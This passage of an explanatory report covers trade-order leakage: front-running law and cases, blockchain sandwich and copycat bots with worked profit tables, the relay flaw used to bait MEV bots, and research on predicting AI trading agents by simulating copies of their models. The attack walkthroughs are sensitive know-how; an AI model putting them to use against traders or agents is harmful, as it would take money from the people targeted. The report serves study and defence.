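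*Differentially Private Call Auctions and Market Impact* (2020) applies differential privacy to the exchange. Its auctions add random noise so that outsiders can infer less about any one trader's order from the result. Larger orders get weaker protection. Américo and colleagues doubt that switching to such auctions is practical at present, because most traders want to trade continuously and immediately.

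### Choosing between cost and detectability

Américo and colleagues argue that a fund should measure trading activity because prices are noisy and because a cost test detects leakage only after someone has exploited it. The bank BNP Paribas has adopted a related approach. Its *Cracking the Code* describes using machine learning to estimate leakage while an order is running and adjust the algorithm in response. The bank sells this service, and its leakage estimates can't replace evidence that clients pay less.

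A detectability measure covers only the data the fund thought to include. An algorithm with little effect on ten-minute volume might still be detectable because it sends every order exactly on the second. The measure also counts all detection as harmful. The visible TWAP programs on Hyperliquid would fail almost any such test, yet Barone and Lillo found that these programs attracted more orders on the other side.

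For a single fund, measuring detectability is still the more practical way to find small leaks, because the fund can compare its trades with ordinary market data instead of waiting years for a cost difference to emerge. It can easily remove regular patterns in trade size and timing, and reserve randomised cost tests for choices that might change costs by 5 or 10 basis points.

Neither approach works well if one trader learns about the order privately, because public data may barely change and the cost may be hard to separate from the effect of news. Records that identify each trader are more useful here. *Brokers and order flow leakage* (Franzoni, Barbon and colleagues, 2019), the study of forced fund sales mentioned earlier, used trade-level data to follow the other clients of the brokers handling the sales. It estimated that predators earned about 25 basis points over ten days. A fund can't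 run this test because it doesn't know who its broker's other clients are or what they traded.

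## Where the law separates front-running from lawful anticipation

A trader can learn about a fund's order from the fund's broker or infer it from public trades. The resulting trades may be identical and cost the fund the same amount, but acting on the broker's information can be a crime, while acting on the inference is generally legal. Legality depends on how the trader got the information and whether the trader deceived anyone, not just on who traded first.

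The SEC distinguished front-running from order anticipation in its 2010 release. A firm already breaks the law if it violates a duty to a large buyer, or misappropriates information about the buyer's order, and then trades on that information to the buyer's detriment. The SEC counted forms of front-running among these offences and used "order anticipation" only for methods without such misconduct.

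| Case | Usual legal position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A broker buys for itself before filling a client's large purchase | Illegal | The client shared the order so that the broker could carry it out |
| A dealer hedges before a client has agreed to a trade | Depends on the contract, the disclosures and the dealer's purpose | The dealer trades at its own risk, but uses what the client told it |
| A bank employee tells hedge funds about a coming block sale | Illegal | The seller shared the plan in confidence |
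| A fund infers an order from public trades | Legal | The fund owes the other investor no duty and has deceived nobody |
| A fund buys a stock after an index provider announces that it will join an index | Legal | Everyone has the same information |

A fund can legally buy before an index change is announced if it predicted the change from published criteria, but not if an employee of the index provider leaked it. A fund that uses false orders to provoke other traders risks a spoofing conviction.

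### US rules for brokers

FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, bars a broker that has confidential information about an imminent block trade from trading the stock, or a related option or future, until the information is public or out of date (*5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*). A trade of 10,000 shares or more generally counts as a block. The ban also covers accounts the broker manages and customers it has tipped off. The original rule took effect in December 1987, and *Regulatory Notice 12-52* extended it to more kinds of securities in 2013.

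Splitting a block into small trades does not remove this protection if the whole order could move the market. The information becomes public only when the entire block has traded and the trades have appeared in the public record. In the first worked example, a rival that recognises the fund's pattern after three slices may lawfully buy ahead of the remaining 270,000 shares, but the fund's broker may not, even though it could have spotted the same pattern in the public data.

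A broker may still trade to help fill the order, for instance by buying shares to sell to the client in one block. It must minimise any harm to the client, must not put its own interests first, and needs the client's consent. But the broker can get that consent by sending a letter and receiving no objection, so a fund that ignores the letter may have agreed to the practice. Departments of the firm that are walled off from information about the order can also keep trading.

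A separate rule, FINRA Rule 5320, covers smaller orders. If a customer is waiting to buy 500 shares at $50.00 and the broker buys some for itself at $49.99, the broker generally has to fill the customer's order at $49.99 or better.

Prosecutors can also use the general fraud laws, which apply to people who are not brokers. Under the misappropriation theory, it is an offence to use confidential information in a way that the person who entrusted you with it did not permit. The jury instructions quoted in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Johnson v. United States* (2025) required a relationship of trust, confidential information that the client provided through it, secret use of that information for the defendant's benefit that harmed or could have harmed the client, and intent to defraud. A rival that reads public trades has no such relationship with the fund and has received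 no confidential information from it.

### Pending orders as inside information in Europe

The European Union's ban on insider dealing covers trading on information about client orders. The Market Abuse Regulation, in the version published by EUR-Lex (2024), defines inside information to include information from a client about a pending order, if it is precise and would probably move the price significantly once public. The definition also covers knowledge of pending orders gained from managing a fund or a firm's own account. An employee who buys shares just before the employer's fund does can therefore be an insider dealer.

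The ban applies to anyone who knows, or ought to know, that the information is inside information. A hedge fund that trades on a broker's tip can break the ban even if it owes the client no duty. The ban also covers using the information to cancel or change an earlier order.

Brokers, market makers and funds need exceptions to do their jobs. A broker may carry out the order it has received, and a market maker may keep trading legitimately in the normal course of business. An investor may act on its own decision to trade. Without this last exception, a fund buying the second slice of a large order would be trading on secret knowledge of its own plan. An adviser to the EU's top court took a similar view of brokers who simply execute orders, in a non-binding opinion reported in MLex's *Executing client orders doesn't amount to insider dealing, EU court opinion says* (2026).

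### Mark Johnson and HSBC's currency trade

The law is less clear when a bank sells to a client from its own holdings instead of acting as the client's agent. In 2011, the oil and gas company Cairn Energy needed to convert about $3.5 billion into pounds after selling a business in India. It hired HSBC and chose a "fix" transaction, in which the bank sells the pounds at a benchmark rate. The benchmark was the average price of trades during the minute around 3 p.m.

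HSBC charged no fee and hoped to buy the pounds for less than the fix. A bank in this position has to buy beforehand, and its buying can raise the rate the client pays. If it buys 2.25 billion pounds at an average of $1.565 and the fix is $1.568, it makes $6.75 million.

Cairn ordered 1.2 billion pounds from HSBC at 1:56 p.m. on December 7 and raised the order to about 2.25 billion at 2:28. At 2:54, HSBC still needed 1.2 billion pounds, which its trader bought in the six minutes before the fix. The pound reached its highest price of the day at the fix. Mark Johnson, HSBC's global head of currency trading, had told a colleague that Cairn would "squeal" if the rate passed $1.5730. By his account, the rate had been around $1.5630 when Cairn called, and a one-cent rise would cost Cairn $22.5 million.

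Johnson and other HSBC traders had also bought pounds for the bank's own accounts before Cairn placed the order. They used many of those pounds to fill the order and sold the rest when the price peaked. HSBC made about $7 million in total. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Global Head of HSBC's Foreign Exchange Cash-Trading Found Guilty* described the scheme as front-running. Johnson served a two-year sentence for wire fraud.

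Prosecutors had given the jury two theories, misappropriation and "right to control", under which Johnson had deprived Cairn of information it needed to make its decision. The Supreme Court rejected right to control in another case in 2023. Because the jury had not said which theory it accepted, Johnson asked the courts to set aside his conviction, and in July 2025 the Second Circuit ordered a lower court to grant his request.

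The judges thought the misappropriation case was weak for two reasons. First, HSBC and Cairn had agreed that each was acting for itself, and their contract disclaimed any duty of trust. A confidentiality agreement did not create such a duty by itself. Second, a currency dealer can't fill a fix order without trading ahead of it. Prosecutors therefore had to show that Johnson had used the information abnormally, but their own evidence suggested that the trader who bought the pounds had worked as he normally did.

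The BBC's *Former HSBC trader has fraud conviction overturned* reported a "full acquittal", but the court thought there was a strong inference that Johnson had intentionally pushed up the fix, and it found clear evidence that he misled Cairn afterwards about why the price had risen. It also accepted that a reasonable jury could have convicted him of misappropriation alone.

A similar prosecution had already failed. Robert Bogucki ran Barclays' currency trading desk in New York when Hewlett-Packard was preparing an $8 billion transaction in 2011. Prosecutors accused him of manipulating currency options before the transaction. Stempel (2019) reported for Reuters that the judge acquitted him before the case went to the jury because the evidence was too weak. Reed Smith (2019), a law firm, wrote that the ruling cast doubt on when prosecutors could use wire fraud law against front-running. US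 commodities law also prohibits front-running if a broker engages in fraud and manipulation.

Under these cases, a large company's protection depends on the terms it negotiates. HSBC had also offered to act as Cairn's agent for a commission. Under that arrangement, secretly buying pounds for the bank's own profit would have been much easier to prosecute.

### Morgan Stanley's block trades

A private equity firm that wants to sell a large holding often invites several banks to bid for all of it after the market closes. The winning bank resells the shares to investors and bears the loss if the price falls before it sells them. Sellers usually ask the banks to keep the plan secret.

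The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024) found that between June 2018 and August 2021, two Morgan Stanley employees told selected investors about upcoming stock sales. The investors sold the stock short, meaning they sold borrowed shares that they would have to return later. If Morgan Stanley won the auction, the investors bought shares from the bank to replace the ones they had borrowed.

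In a hypothetical example, a firm is selling 5 million shares of a $50 stock. A fund that has been tipped off sells 1 million shares short at an average of $49.75, and the price closes at $49.50. The bank bids 2% below the close, or $48.51 instead of $49.00, so the seller receives $2.45 million less. The bank then resells the shares at $48.75. The fund buys 1 million of them to cover its short position and makes $1 million, while the bank benefits from having had a buyer for a fifth of the block before it bid.

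According to the SEC (2024), Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million: about $138 million in surrendered gains, $28 million in interest and an $83 million penalty. Payments in a parallel criminal settlement offset part of the total. Pawan Passi, who had run the desk, paid $250,000 and accepted restrictions on working in the industry.

Morgan Stanley and the sellers had opposing interests, as HSBC and Cairn did, but Morgan Stanley had assured the sellers that it would keep their plans confidential and then leaked them to outsiders. That made deception easier to show. Morgan Stanley also acknowledged the facts in its agreement with prosecutors, so no court had to decide whether the bank owed the sellers a duty of trust.

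Other investors could legally have sold the same stocks short. Early investors in a company usually can't sell until a set period after it goes public, and the prospectus gives the date. The SEC noted that traders may anticipate sales around such dates, though they don't know the exact size or timing. A fund that sells short after the seller's bank tips it off is using leaked confidential information rather than forecasting from the prospectus.

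### Hedging before the client agrees

Dealers often trade after a client asks for a price but before the client accepts one, a practice called pre-hedging. It can let a dealer offer a better price on a large trade, because the dealer has already covered part of its risk. It can also make the client pay more, especially if the client asks several dealers.

Suppose a fund asks five dealers to quote for 200,000 shares, and each buys 20,000 before replying. If every 10,000 shares raise the price by half a cent, as in the first worked example, the price rises 5 cents before the fund accepts a quote. If the winning quote includes that rise, the fund pays $10,000 more. The four losing dealers then have 80,000 shares they don't need. When they sell, the winner may be able to buy the rest for less, but the fund has already agreed to its price.

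In November 2025, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of market regulators, published standards for pre-hedging. According to the law firm CMS, the definition requires the dealer to be trading for its own account, in response to an anticipated client trade whose terms are not yet final. The dealer must also be managing the risk of that trade and must intend to benefit the client, so buying only to profit from the client's order does not qualify.

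IOSCO also recommends that dealers limit their effect on the market, disclose their practices to clients and keep records. An earlier draft recommended that dealers obtain consent in advance, but the final version recommends only that they seek it. The benefit to the client can be speed, a better price or the ability to trade a large amount. This range is reasonable, but it makes the standard hard to enforce, because a dealer can point to some benefit even when the client paid more.

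Linklaters' *IOSCO finalises guidance on pre-hedging* points out that the standards are not legally binding, and each country decides whether to adopt them. Hemstedt (2025), in *IOSCO Publishes Report on Pre-Hedging*, thought they gave little clarity beyond the advice on consent. Boris Molls, head of markets at the company that manages BT's pension scheme, was more critical. He called pre-hedging "in most instances just another word for front-running", according to The DESK's *IOSCO sets pre-hedging guard rails, amid calls for ban*.

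A dealer in the EU must also consider the insider-dealing ban. Information about a future event can be precise enough to count as inside information if the event can reasonably be expected to happen. A request for a price on a very large trade might meet that test. The dealer could rely on the exception for market makers, but regulators can still punish the dealer if they establish that it traded for an illegitimate reason.

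### What the SEC asked in 2010 and whether to widen the ban

In its 2010 release, the SEC asked whether order anticipation harmed institutions and transferred wealth from ordinary savers to trading firms. It also asked whether faster technology had made the practice more common, or whether competition between fast traders had made it less profitable. Finally, it asked how a rule could stop order anticipation without stopping useful trading.

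Hudson River Trading (2010), a high-speed trading firm, replied that its strategies supplied liquidity and helped prices reflect information. The SEC had received more than 170 letters by the time it held a public discussion in June, a month after the flash crash. In 2015, the SEC set up an advisory committee on market structure. The committee's first meeting was about the order protection rule, according to The National Law Review. In a speech titled *Optimizing Our Equity Market Structure*, the SEC's chair told the committee that staff were working on a rule against aggressive short-term trading when liquidity was most vulnerable. The SEC never adopted that rule and did not ban order anticipation.

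The case for a ban starts with the harm to the investor. The rival in the first worked example costs the fund $4,050 whether the rival learned of the order from a broker or from a pattern in the data. As detection software improves, traders can get more of the same information without anyone breaking a promise. The SEC also noted that a large buyer can give an anticipator a free option. If the price starts to fall after the anticipator buys, the anticipator can limit its loss by selling to that same buyer.

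The main reply is that prices become informative because traders draw conclusions from other people's orders. A market maker that raises its price after a run of purchases is also guessing that a large buyer is present. If it had to ignore those purchases, it would keep selling too cheaply to anyone with good news about the company. Yang and Zhu's model partly supports this argument, since back-running in the model makes the final price more accurate but the earlier price less accurate.

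A ban would also need a way to identify anticipators. The SEC suggested one difference: an investor looking for shares wants to find a seller, while an anticipator is happy to find either a buyer or a seller. But market makers are also happy to find either, and much of their buying alongside a fund is ordinary restocking, as in Korajczyk and Murphy's Canadian data.

Regulators could instead ban only the small test orders that traders send to detect a large order. As in a spoofing case, regulators would have to prove why a trader sent the orders. That would be harder than it was with Coscia or Sarao, because test orders are real offers to trade and many are filled.

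## Blockchain exchanges where orders are public before they trade, 2019–2026

On many blockchain exchanges, an anticipator can read a large order before it trades and simulate its execution to see the result, whereas a lawful anticipator on a stock exchange has to infer the order from trades that have already happened.

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. The Ethereum blockchain, whose currency is ETH, also runs programs called smart contracts, some of which work as exchanges. To trade, a user sends a signed transaction across the network, where it usually waits for a few seconds in a public queue called the mempool. Validators, who replaced miners in 2022, then collect waiting transactions into a block and add it to the record. They can put the transactions in any order, but by default the highest fees go first, so a bot can get ahead of a waiting trade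 by paying a higher fee.

### Running someone else's trade in advance

Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, point to two properties of transactions that help such a bot. A transaction always produces the same result from the same starting state, so the bot can copy the current state of the blockchain, run the waiting transaction and some of its own on the copy, and see exactly what each account would end up with. A single transaction can also contain several trades that all succeed or all fail, so a bot that buys a token on one exchange to sell on another can't be left holding the token because the sale failed.

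The rival in the first worked example could lose money by mistaking a small order for a large one. A bot that reads the order itself doesn't have this problem, though another transaction may execute first and change the starting state. The bot also has access only to the transaction the user has sent, not to how the user decided to send it or what the user will trade next.

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), an early study of these bots, found that they had taken at least $6 million from opportunities in which one transaction guaranteed a gain. In one case from November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, probably because of a typing error. A bot bought the token from another offer on the same exchange and sold it to that person in a single transaction. The bots competed by raising the fees they offered. In one contest, two of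 them pushed the fee rate from 25.10 to 28.81 in 1.7 seconds.

Those fees go to whoever assembles the block, who can also make the profitable trade themselves. Daian and colleagues called the total available to miners "miner extractable value", or MEV. They warned that if MEV were large enough, miners could rewrite earlier blocks to capture it, which would make the record unreliable.

### Bots that copy any profitable transaction

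Some bots try to imitate any kind of profitable trade. They take a waiting transaction, replace the sender's address with their own, and run the altered version on a copy of the blockchain. If it makes money, they send it with a higher fee than the original.

Paradigm's *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (2020) describes how staff at the investment firm lost $12,000 to a front-running bot while trying to rescue tokens that a user had accidentally sent to a contract from which anyone could withdraw them. The tokens had sat untouched for about eight hours. To hide the withdrawal, the rescuers split it into two transactions. The first switched on a contract they had written, and the second would withdraw the tokens only if that contract was on. They wanted both in the same block, so that the second would fail if a bot tested it alone. But the second missed the block. Because the contract was already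 on, the withdrawal now worked when tested, and a bot took the tokens within seconds.

The 2021 study by Qin and colleagues presented the first concrete algorithm for this kind of copying. Run on 32 months of past data, the algorithm could have made $35.37 million. Traders had already begun to protect themselves with contracts that worked only for their owner's address, so a simple copy would fail.

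In *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023) automated a way around this protection. Their program runs the original transaction, finds the contracts whose checks block the copy, and makes new versions without those checks. It then tests whether the altered transaction would be profitable. This took an average of 0.07 seconds, while a new Ethereum block appeared about every 13 seconds. In the year to July 2022, the program could have made $148.96 million on Ethereum. This figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes the attacker can always go first and has no competitors running the same program.

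The program works without a model of why a transaction makes money, but it needs an original to copy. Qin, Livshits and colleagues suggest that validators could use such copying for defence. Over the same year, their program could have copied 35 known attacks on financial contracts on two blockchains. A validator that copied an attack in time could take the money before the thief and return it to the victims, though nothing would force the validator to do so.

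### A sandwich attack step by step

Copying a trade works only if the trade is profitable for anyone who makes it. An ordinary purchase isn't, but a bot can still profit from one by buying just before it and selling just after, which traders call a sandwich attack.

Many blockchain exchanges have no order book. A contract holds a pool of two assets and sets the price by a formula, most commonly the constant-product rule:

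$$x \times y = k$$

Here *x* is the amount of ETH in the pool, *y* is the number of dollars, and *k* stays the same after every trade. In practice the dollars are stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. Suppose a pool that charges no fees holds 1,000 ETH and $2,000,000, so the starting price is $2,000 per ETH. A buyer who spends $100,000 raises the pool's dollars to $2,100,000. Its ETH must then fall to 2,000,000,000 ÷ 2,100,000, or 952.38, so the buyer gets 47.62 ETH.

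Now a bot sees this purchase waiting and puts its own trades on either side of it.

| Step | Pays | Receives | Left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker buys | $100,000 | 47.62 ETH | 952.38 ETH and $2,100,000 |
| Buyer's trade | $100,000 | 43.29 ETH | 909.09 ETH and $2,200,000 |
| Attacker sells | 47.62 ETH | $109,502 | 956.71 ETH and $2,090,498 |

The attacker makes $9,502 within a single block. The buyer gets 43.29 ETH, which is 4.33 ETH (9.1%) less than without the attack. Competition between bots doesn't help the buyer, unlike competition between the predators in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. If a second bot wants the same opportunity, the two bid up the fee, and most of the $9,502 may go to the validator, but the buyer gets the same amount of ETH.

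The 2021 study found 750,529 sandwich attacks on Ethereum between December 2018 and August 2021, with a total profit of $174.34 million, or about $232 each. Profits from arbitrage between exchanges and the forced sale of borrowers' collateral brought the total to $540.54 million. These figures predate validators and many current defences, so they are a poor guide to what traders lose in 2026.

### Limits, private channels and batches

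The simplest defence is a slippage limit, which cancels a trade if the buyer would receive too little. A buyer who expects 47.62 ETH and tolerates 1% less will accept no less than 47.14 ETH. The attacker can still push the price up to that limit, so it sizes its first purchase accordingly.

| Tolerance | Buyer's minimum | Most the attacker can spend first | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47.57 ETH | $1,025 | $105 |
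| 1% | 47.14 ETH | $10,321 | $1,050 |
| 5% | 45.24 ETH | $53,224 | $5,237 |

The buyer can lose up to roughly the tolerance multiplied by the size of the trade. A low tolerance limits this loss but makes the trade more likely to fail. At 0.1%, an unrelated purchase of slightly more than $1,025 is enough to cancel the trade, and the buyer still pays a network fee.

A buyer can also avoid the public queue by sending the transaction privately to someone who assembles blocks. Most bots then can't see it, but the recipient can, so the buyer has to trust the recipient as a fund trusts a dark pool's operator. Attackers also use private channels, which carried 32% of the sandwich attacks in the 2021 study and 46% of the profit. These channels gave attackers more control over their position in the block. In 99.59% of the private attacks, no other transaction came between the attacker's trades and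 the victim's, while some public attacks had more than 200 in between.

Batch auctions, like those proposed for stock exchanges, remove the advantage of going first. If the buyer and the attacker each spend $100,000 in one batch, and the pool fills them together, each gets 45.45 ETH at $2,200. The attacker then has to sell in a later batch, so its profit, nearly certain without batching, now depends on what other traders do. If nobody else trades, the attacker still makes about $4,800. But other traders have time to notice the high price and sell too, and if they bring it back to $2,000, the attacker loses about $9,100.

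### The brothers who baited the bots

A sandwich bot is predictable because it attacks any waiting trade that its simulation shows to be profitable. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno exploited this predictability to take about $25 million from several bots. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* alleged that they had planned for months and learned how their targets traded.

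The brothers sent eight bait transactions that they knew the bots would try to sandwich. According to the indictment, quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*, the bots responded by spending about $25 million in stablecoins on thinly traded tokens. At the trial, prosecutors cited a bot that paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

The constant-product rule shows why that was so dangerous. Suppose a pool holds $1,000 and 1,000 tokens worth a dollar each. A bot that spends $1 million gets 999 of the tokens. Anyone who then sells the pool 1,000 tokens, worth $1,000 before the bot's purchase, receives about $1 million. The bot would make such a purchase only if its own sale were guaranteed to execute straight after the bait.

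The bots relied on a system that was supposed to guarantee this order. Most validators use MEV-Boost, software that lets specialist builders assemble their blocks. A relay first shows the validator only a summary of the block, called a header. The validator must sign the header, which commits it to the block, before it receives the contents. Without this step, a validator could read the bots' private trades and take the profit.

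*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains how the brothers got around it. Their validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents. The brothers could then see the bots' purchases and replace the rest of each sandwich with their own transactions, which left the bots holding tokens they could not sell for close to what they had paid. Developers have since fixed the flaw.

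Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and two conspiracy offences. The jury could not agree after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted both men of all charges, so there will be no retrial.

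Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay did not check them. She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

The brothers sent the bait transactions to provoke a reaction, much as a spoofer does with orders. But Clarke found no misrepresentation in them either, and noted that the brothers had not placed them on a regulated market with rules against such conduct, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Coscia and the JPMorgan traders had used exchanges where US law specifically bans spoofing. Clarke did not decide whether the brothers had broken some other law, so the ruling doesn't make baiting bots legal in general.

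### Orders announced in advance on Hyperliquid

Hyperliquid also runs on a blockchain, but it has an order book like a stock exchange's. Its main products are perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. When a trader uses the exchange's own TWAP program, everyone can see the order's direction, total size and duration as soon as it starts. This disclosure is close to the sunshine trading that Admati and Pfleiderer modelled.

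Barone and Lillo compared about 465,000 of these public orders with 4.3 million that traders had split up themselves without announcing them. The data cover 201 markets and $1.93 trillion of trading between July 2025 and March 2026. They treated ten or more market orders as one unannounced order if they came from the same address, in the same direction, with gaps of less than 30 minutes.

The announced orders typically moved prices about 9 basis points less by the time they finished than comparable hidden orders did. The difference was largest for orders that finished quickly. Hidden orders typically had more than five times the impact of announced ones when less than 0.3% of a day's trading took place during the order, but the difference almost disappeared when that share was above 3%.

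Announced orders also left a smaller lasting price move, by 5.0 to 5.5 basis points at several points after the order had finished. One would expect this if announced orders contained less information.

Traders who did not announce their orders seemed to face higher costs when others did, as Admati and Pfleiderer had predicted. When the share of visible TWAP trading in the same direction was 10 percentage points higher, a hidden order cost 0.8 to 0.9 basis points more. Some of that increase arose because the visible orders themselves pushed up the price. After Barone and Lillo allowed for this, the extra cost at the end of the order fell to about 0.6 basis points, with a wide margin of error.

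After a program began, the side of the order book that could fill it also held about $4,200 more in orders near the best price, and the book tilted towards that side. Neither change appeared beforehand, which suggests that traders were responding to the announcement. The bid–ask spread was 0.28 basis points wider than in comparison periods, but much of that gap existed before the program started.

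The deeper book explains little of the 9-point saving directly, because the cost of trading $10,000 at once fell by only 0.025 basis points, or 2.5 cents. Sellers may have replaced their offers faster after each slice, which one-minute snapshots of the book would mostly miss. But the difference may also reflect who uses the TWAP program.

### Who chooses to announce

Traders chose whether to announce or hide their orders. About 87% of the orders came from addresses that used only one of the two methods, and the address alone predicted the method almost perfectly. Barone and Lillo therefore mostly compare different traders, rather than the same trader's results with and without an announcement.

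The two groups also traded differently. The median TWAP order made up 0.45% of the trading while it ran, compared with 3.4% for the median hidden order. Hidden orders traded faster at the beginning and end, while TWAPs traded at a nearly even pace. In the half-hour before an order began, the price moved on average 18 basis points in the order's direction for TWAPs, but 7 basis points against it for hidden orders. Barone and Lillo controlled for the orders' speed and size, and their 9-point result barely changed when they also controlled for the earlier price move.

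They could not control for what each trader knew. Traders with valuable information have good reason to avoid a public program, so TWAP users may be less informed than others. Their orders would then leave smaller lasting price moves even if hidden. The lower impact alone therefore doesn't show that announcing their orders saved TWAP users money.

Admati and Pfleiderer's theory predicts that announcing orders saves more in markets where informed trading is a bigger problem, but Barone and Lillo found no such relationship. They suggest that the effect works at the level of individual orders and that their market-wide measures were too crude to show it. That is possible, but the theory still has less support than it would from the headline figures alone.

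The comparison's baseline is also unusual because every Hyperliquid trade shows the address behind it, so other traders can gradually work out that an unannounced order is under way. The study therefore compares a plan that traders can read at the start with one they can partly infer. It does not show what would happen if a pension fund announced an order that would otherwise be anonymous. A stronger test would randomly hide some TWAP programs from other traders and compare their costs with those of the visible ones.

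### Why visibility has such different effects

A sandwich bot can calculate its selling price before it buys. It buys just before the victim's trade and sells just after it in the same block, so it holds the asset only for a moment and nobody else has time to offer the victim a better price. The pool can't respond either, because it sets prices by formula. The bot faces no added risk if the victim is informed, because it sells before anyone can react to the victim's information.

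A Hyperliquid TWAP trades every 30 seconds and often runs for many minutes or hours. A rival that buys ahead of it has to hold the position while other traders, who can read the same announcement, decide how much to sell. The median program was worth about $9,100 and the median number of slices was 30, which suggests slices of only about $300, compared with the $100,000 that the buyer in the sandwich example spent at once. Competition between sellers can also lower the program's cost, while sandwich bots that compete with each other mainly increase the fees the validator collects.

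The same TWAP would probably do much worse if each slice waited in Ethereum's public queue before trading with a pool. Bots could then sandwich every slice up to its slippage limit, even if many honest sellers had read the announcement. Even on Hyperliquid, a large buyer with valuable information could lose by announcing its order, because other traders would have time to buy alongside it.

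## What the market record suggests for AI agents that anyone can run, 2025–2026

A rival trying to predict an execution algorithm can usually study only the algorithm's trades. But many AI agents run on large language models that anyone can download or pay to use. Before encountering such an agent, a rival can test a copy of the model hundreds of times in the situation the agent will face and see what it does, much as a blockchain bot simulates a pending transaction.

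A rival's copy of the agent is incomplete, because the rival usually doesn't know the agent's instructions, holdings, data sources or controlling software. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different decisions. If the model buys in 70 of 100 private runs, the rival can estimate a roughly 61% to 79% chance of a purchase, but it can't tell whether the agent will buy this time.

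A rival may be able to profit by knowing only the odds that a fund's order is large. In the first worked example, the rival gained $3,900 if the order was large and lost $150 if it had already ended, so the rival would make money on average if it was right more than about 4% of the time.

### A market maker that knew about the order

Jafree and colleagues tested an extreme case where the rival doesn't have to infer anything. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train a market maker in a simulated order book. The market maker received a signal showing whether a TWAP algorithm was buying, selling or absent. The TWAP algorithm started halfway through each session and traded about one share a second, equal to 4.55% of the rest of the market's volume.

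| | TWAP buying | TWAP selling |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker's Sharpe ratio before the TWAP started | 39.6 | 38.2 |
| Market maker's Sharpe ratio while the TWAP ran | 150.4 | −5.0 |
| TWAP's cost without the market maker | 7.05 basis points | 10.36 basis points |
| TWAP's cost with the market maker | 0.24 basis points | 2.31 basis points |

These Sharpe ratios are far higher than a real trader could expect, but the difference between buying and selling is informative. The market maker learned to hold shares while the TWAP pushed the price up. It did not learn to do the opposite when the TWAP was selling, and still held a median of four shares, compared with six when the TWAP was buying. More training did not fix this, so the researchers tested an earlier version.

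The market maker's gains did not come with higher costs for the TWAP than in a market without the trained market maker. But adding any market maker might have lowered the TWAP's costs. In a separate test with a much slower TWAP, costs were also low with a market maker that knew nothing about the order, at −1.04 basis points for purchases and 1.63 for sales.

The market maker could only place and cancel limit orders at the best prices and had no access to the time, so it couldn't buy aggressively just before each slice, as a front-runner would. The experiment shows that a rival can profit from knowing about an order without obviously harming the trader, but it leaves out the most harmful uses of that knowledge.

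### Learning an agent's habits from a few games

An agent's past decisions can reveal something about its private instructions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart studied 91 agents that students had built for a competition (*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, 2026). The agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models but had different prompts and control software. In each game, two agents divided a sum of money or haggled over a price.

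The researchers trained a statistical model on games between 13 other language-model agents, then gave it as many as 16 earlier games played by the agent it had to predict. They also had a small language model read each game, discarded its answer, and used its internal activity as extra data.

The score is how often the predictor rated an offer that the agent accepted as more likely to succeed than one that it rejected, so guessing scores 50%. In the games about dividing money, the best version of the predictor scored 67% when given none of the agent's earlier games and 83% when given 16. It also predicted the agent's next offer, with a typical error of $473 when the sum was $10,000.

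Shapira and colleagues also showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 16 games and asked it what the agent would do. It scored about 77%, although most of the agents ran on the same family of models. The researchers asked Gemini to predict another agent rather than act in its place, so the result is not evidence that private copies are a poor guide. A rival could try many possible instructions on a copy and keep those that reproduce the agent's known decisions, but the study did not test that method. The agents in the study also sent each other messages, which give a predictor more information than anonymous orders on an exchange.

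### Many agents with the same model

If many agents share a model, a rival that studies one copy may learn about all of them. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation between two agents' errors on quiz questions averaged 0.68 when they used the same model and 0.40 when they used different ones. Ten agents with the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 made little difference.

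Part of the similarity came from preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

A calculation shows why this could matter in a market. Suppose *N* agents each buy or sell *s* dollars of a stock, with equal odds, and the correlation between any two decisions is *ρ*. The typical size of their combined net order is

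$$s\sqrt{N\,(1+(N-1)\rho)}$$

For 10,000 agents that each trade $1,000, the results are:

| Correlation | Typical net order |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 |
| 0.40 | $6.3 million |
| 0.68 | $8.2 million |

No rival would bother to trade ahead of a single $1,000 order, but an order for several million dollars might be worth the effort. In this example, using different models reduces the larger order by only about a quarter. But the calculation assumes that trades would be as closely correlated as quiz errors. Begin and colleagues tested fairly small open models on questions about common misconceptions. Real agents would also differ in their instructions and holdings.

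### Six models trading in public

In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures on Hyperliquid in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1. Every two or three minutes, each model received a prompt with market data and a summary of its account, then decided whether to trade. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that anyone could check the trades and read these prompts, but the company kept the general instructions private.

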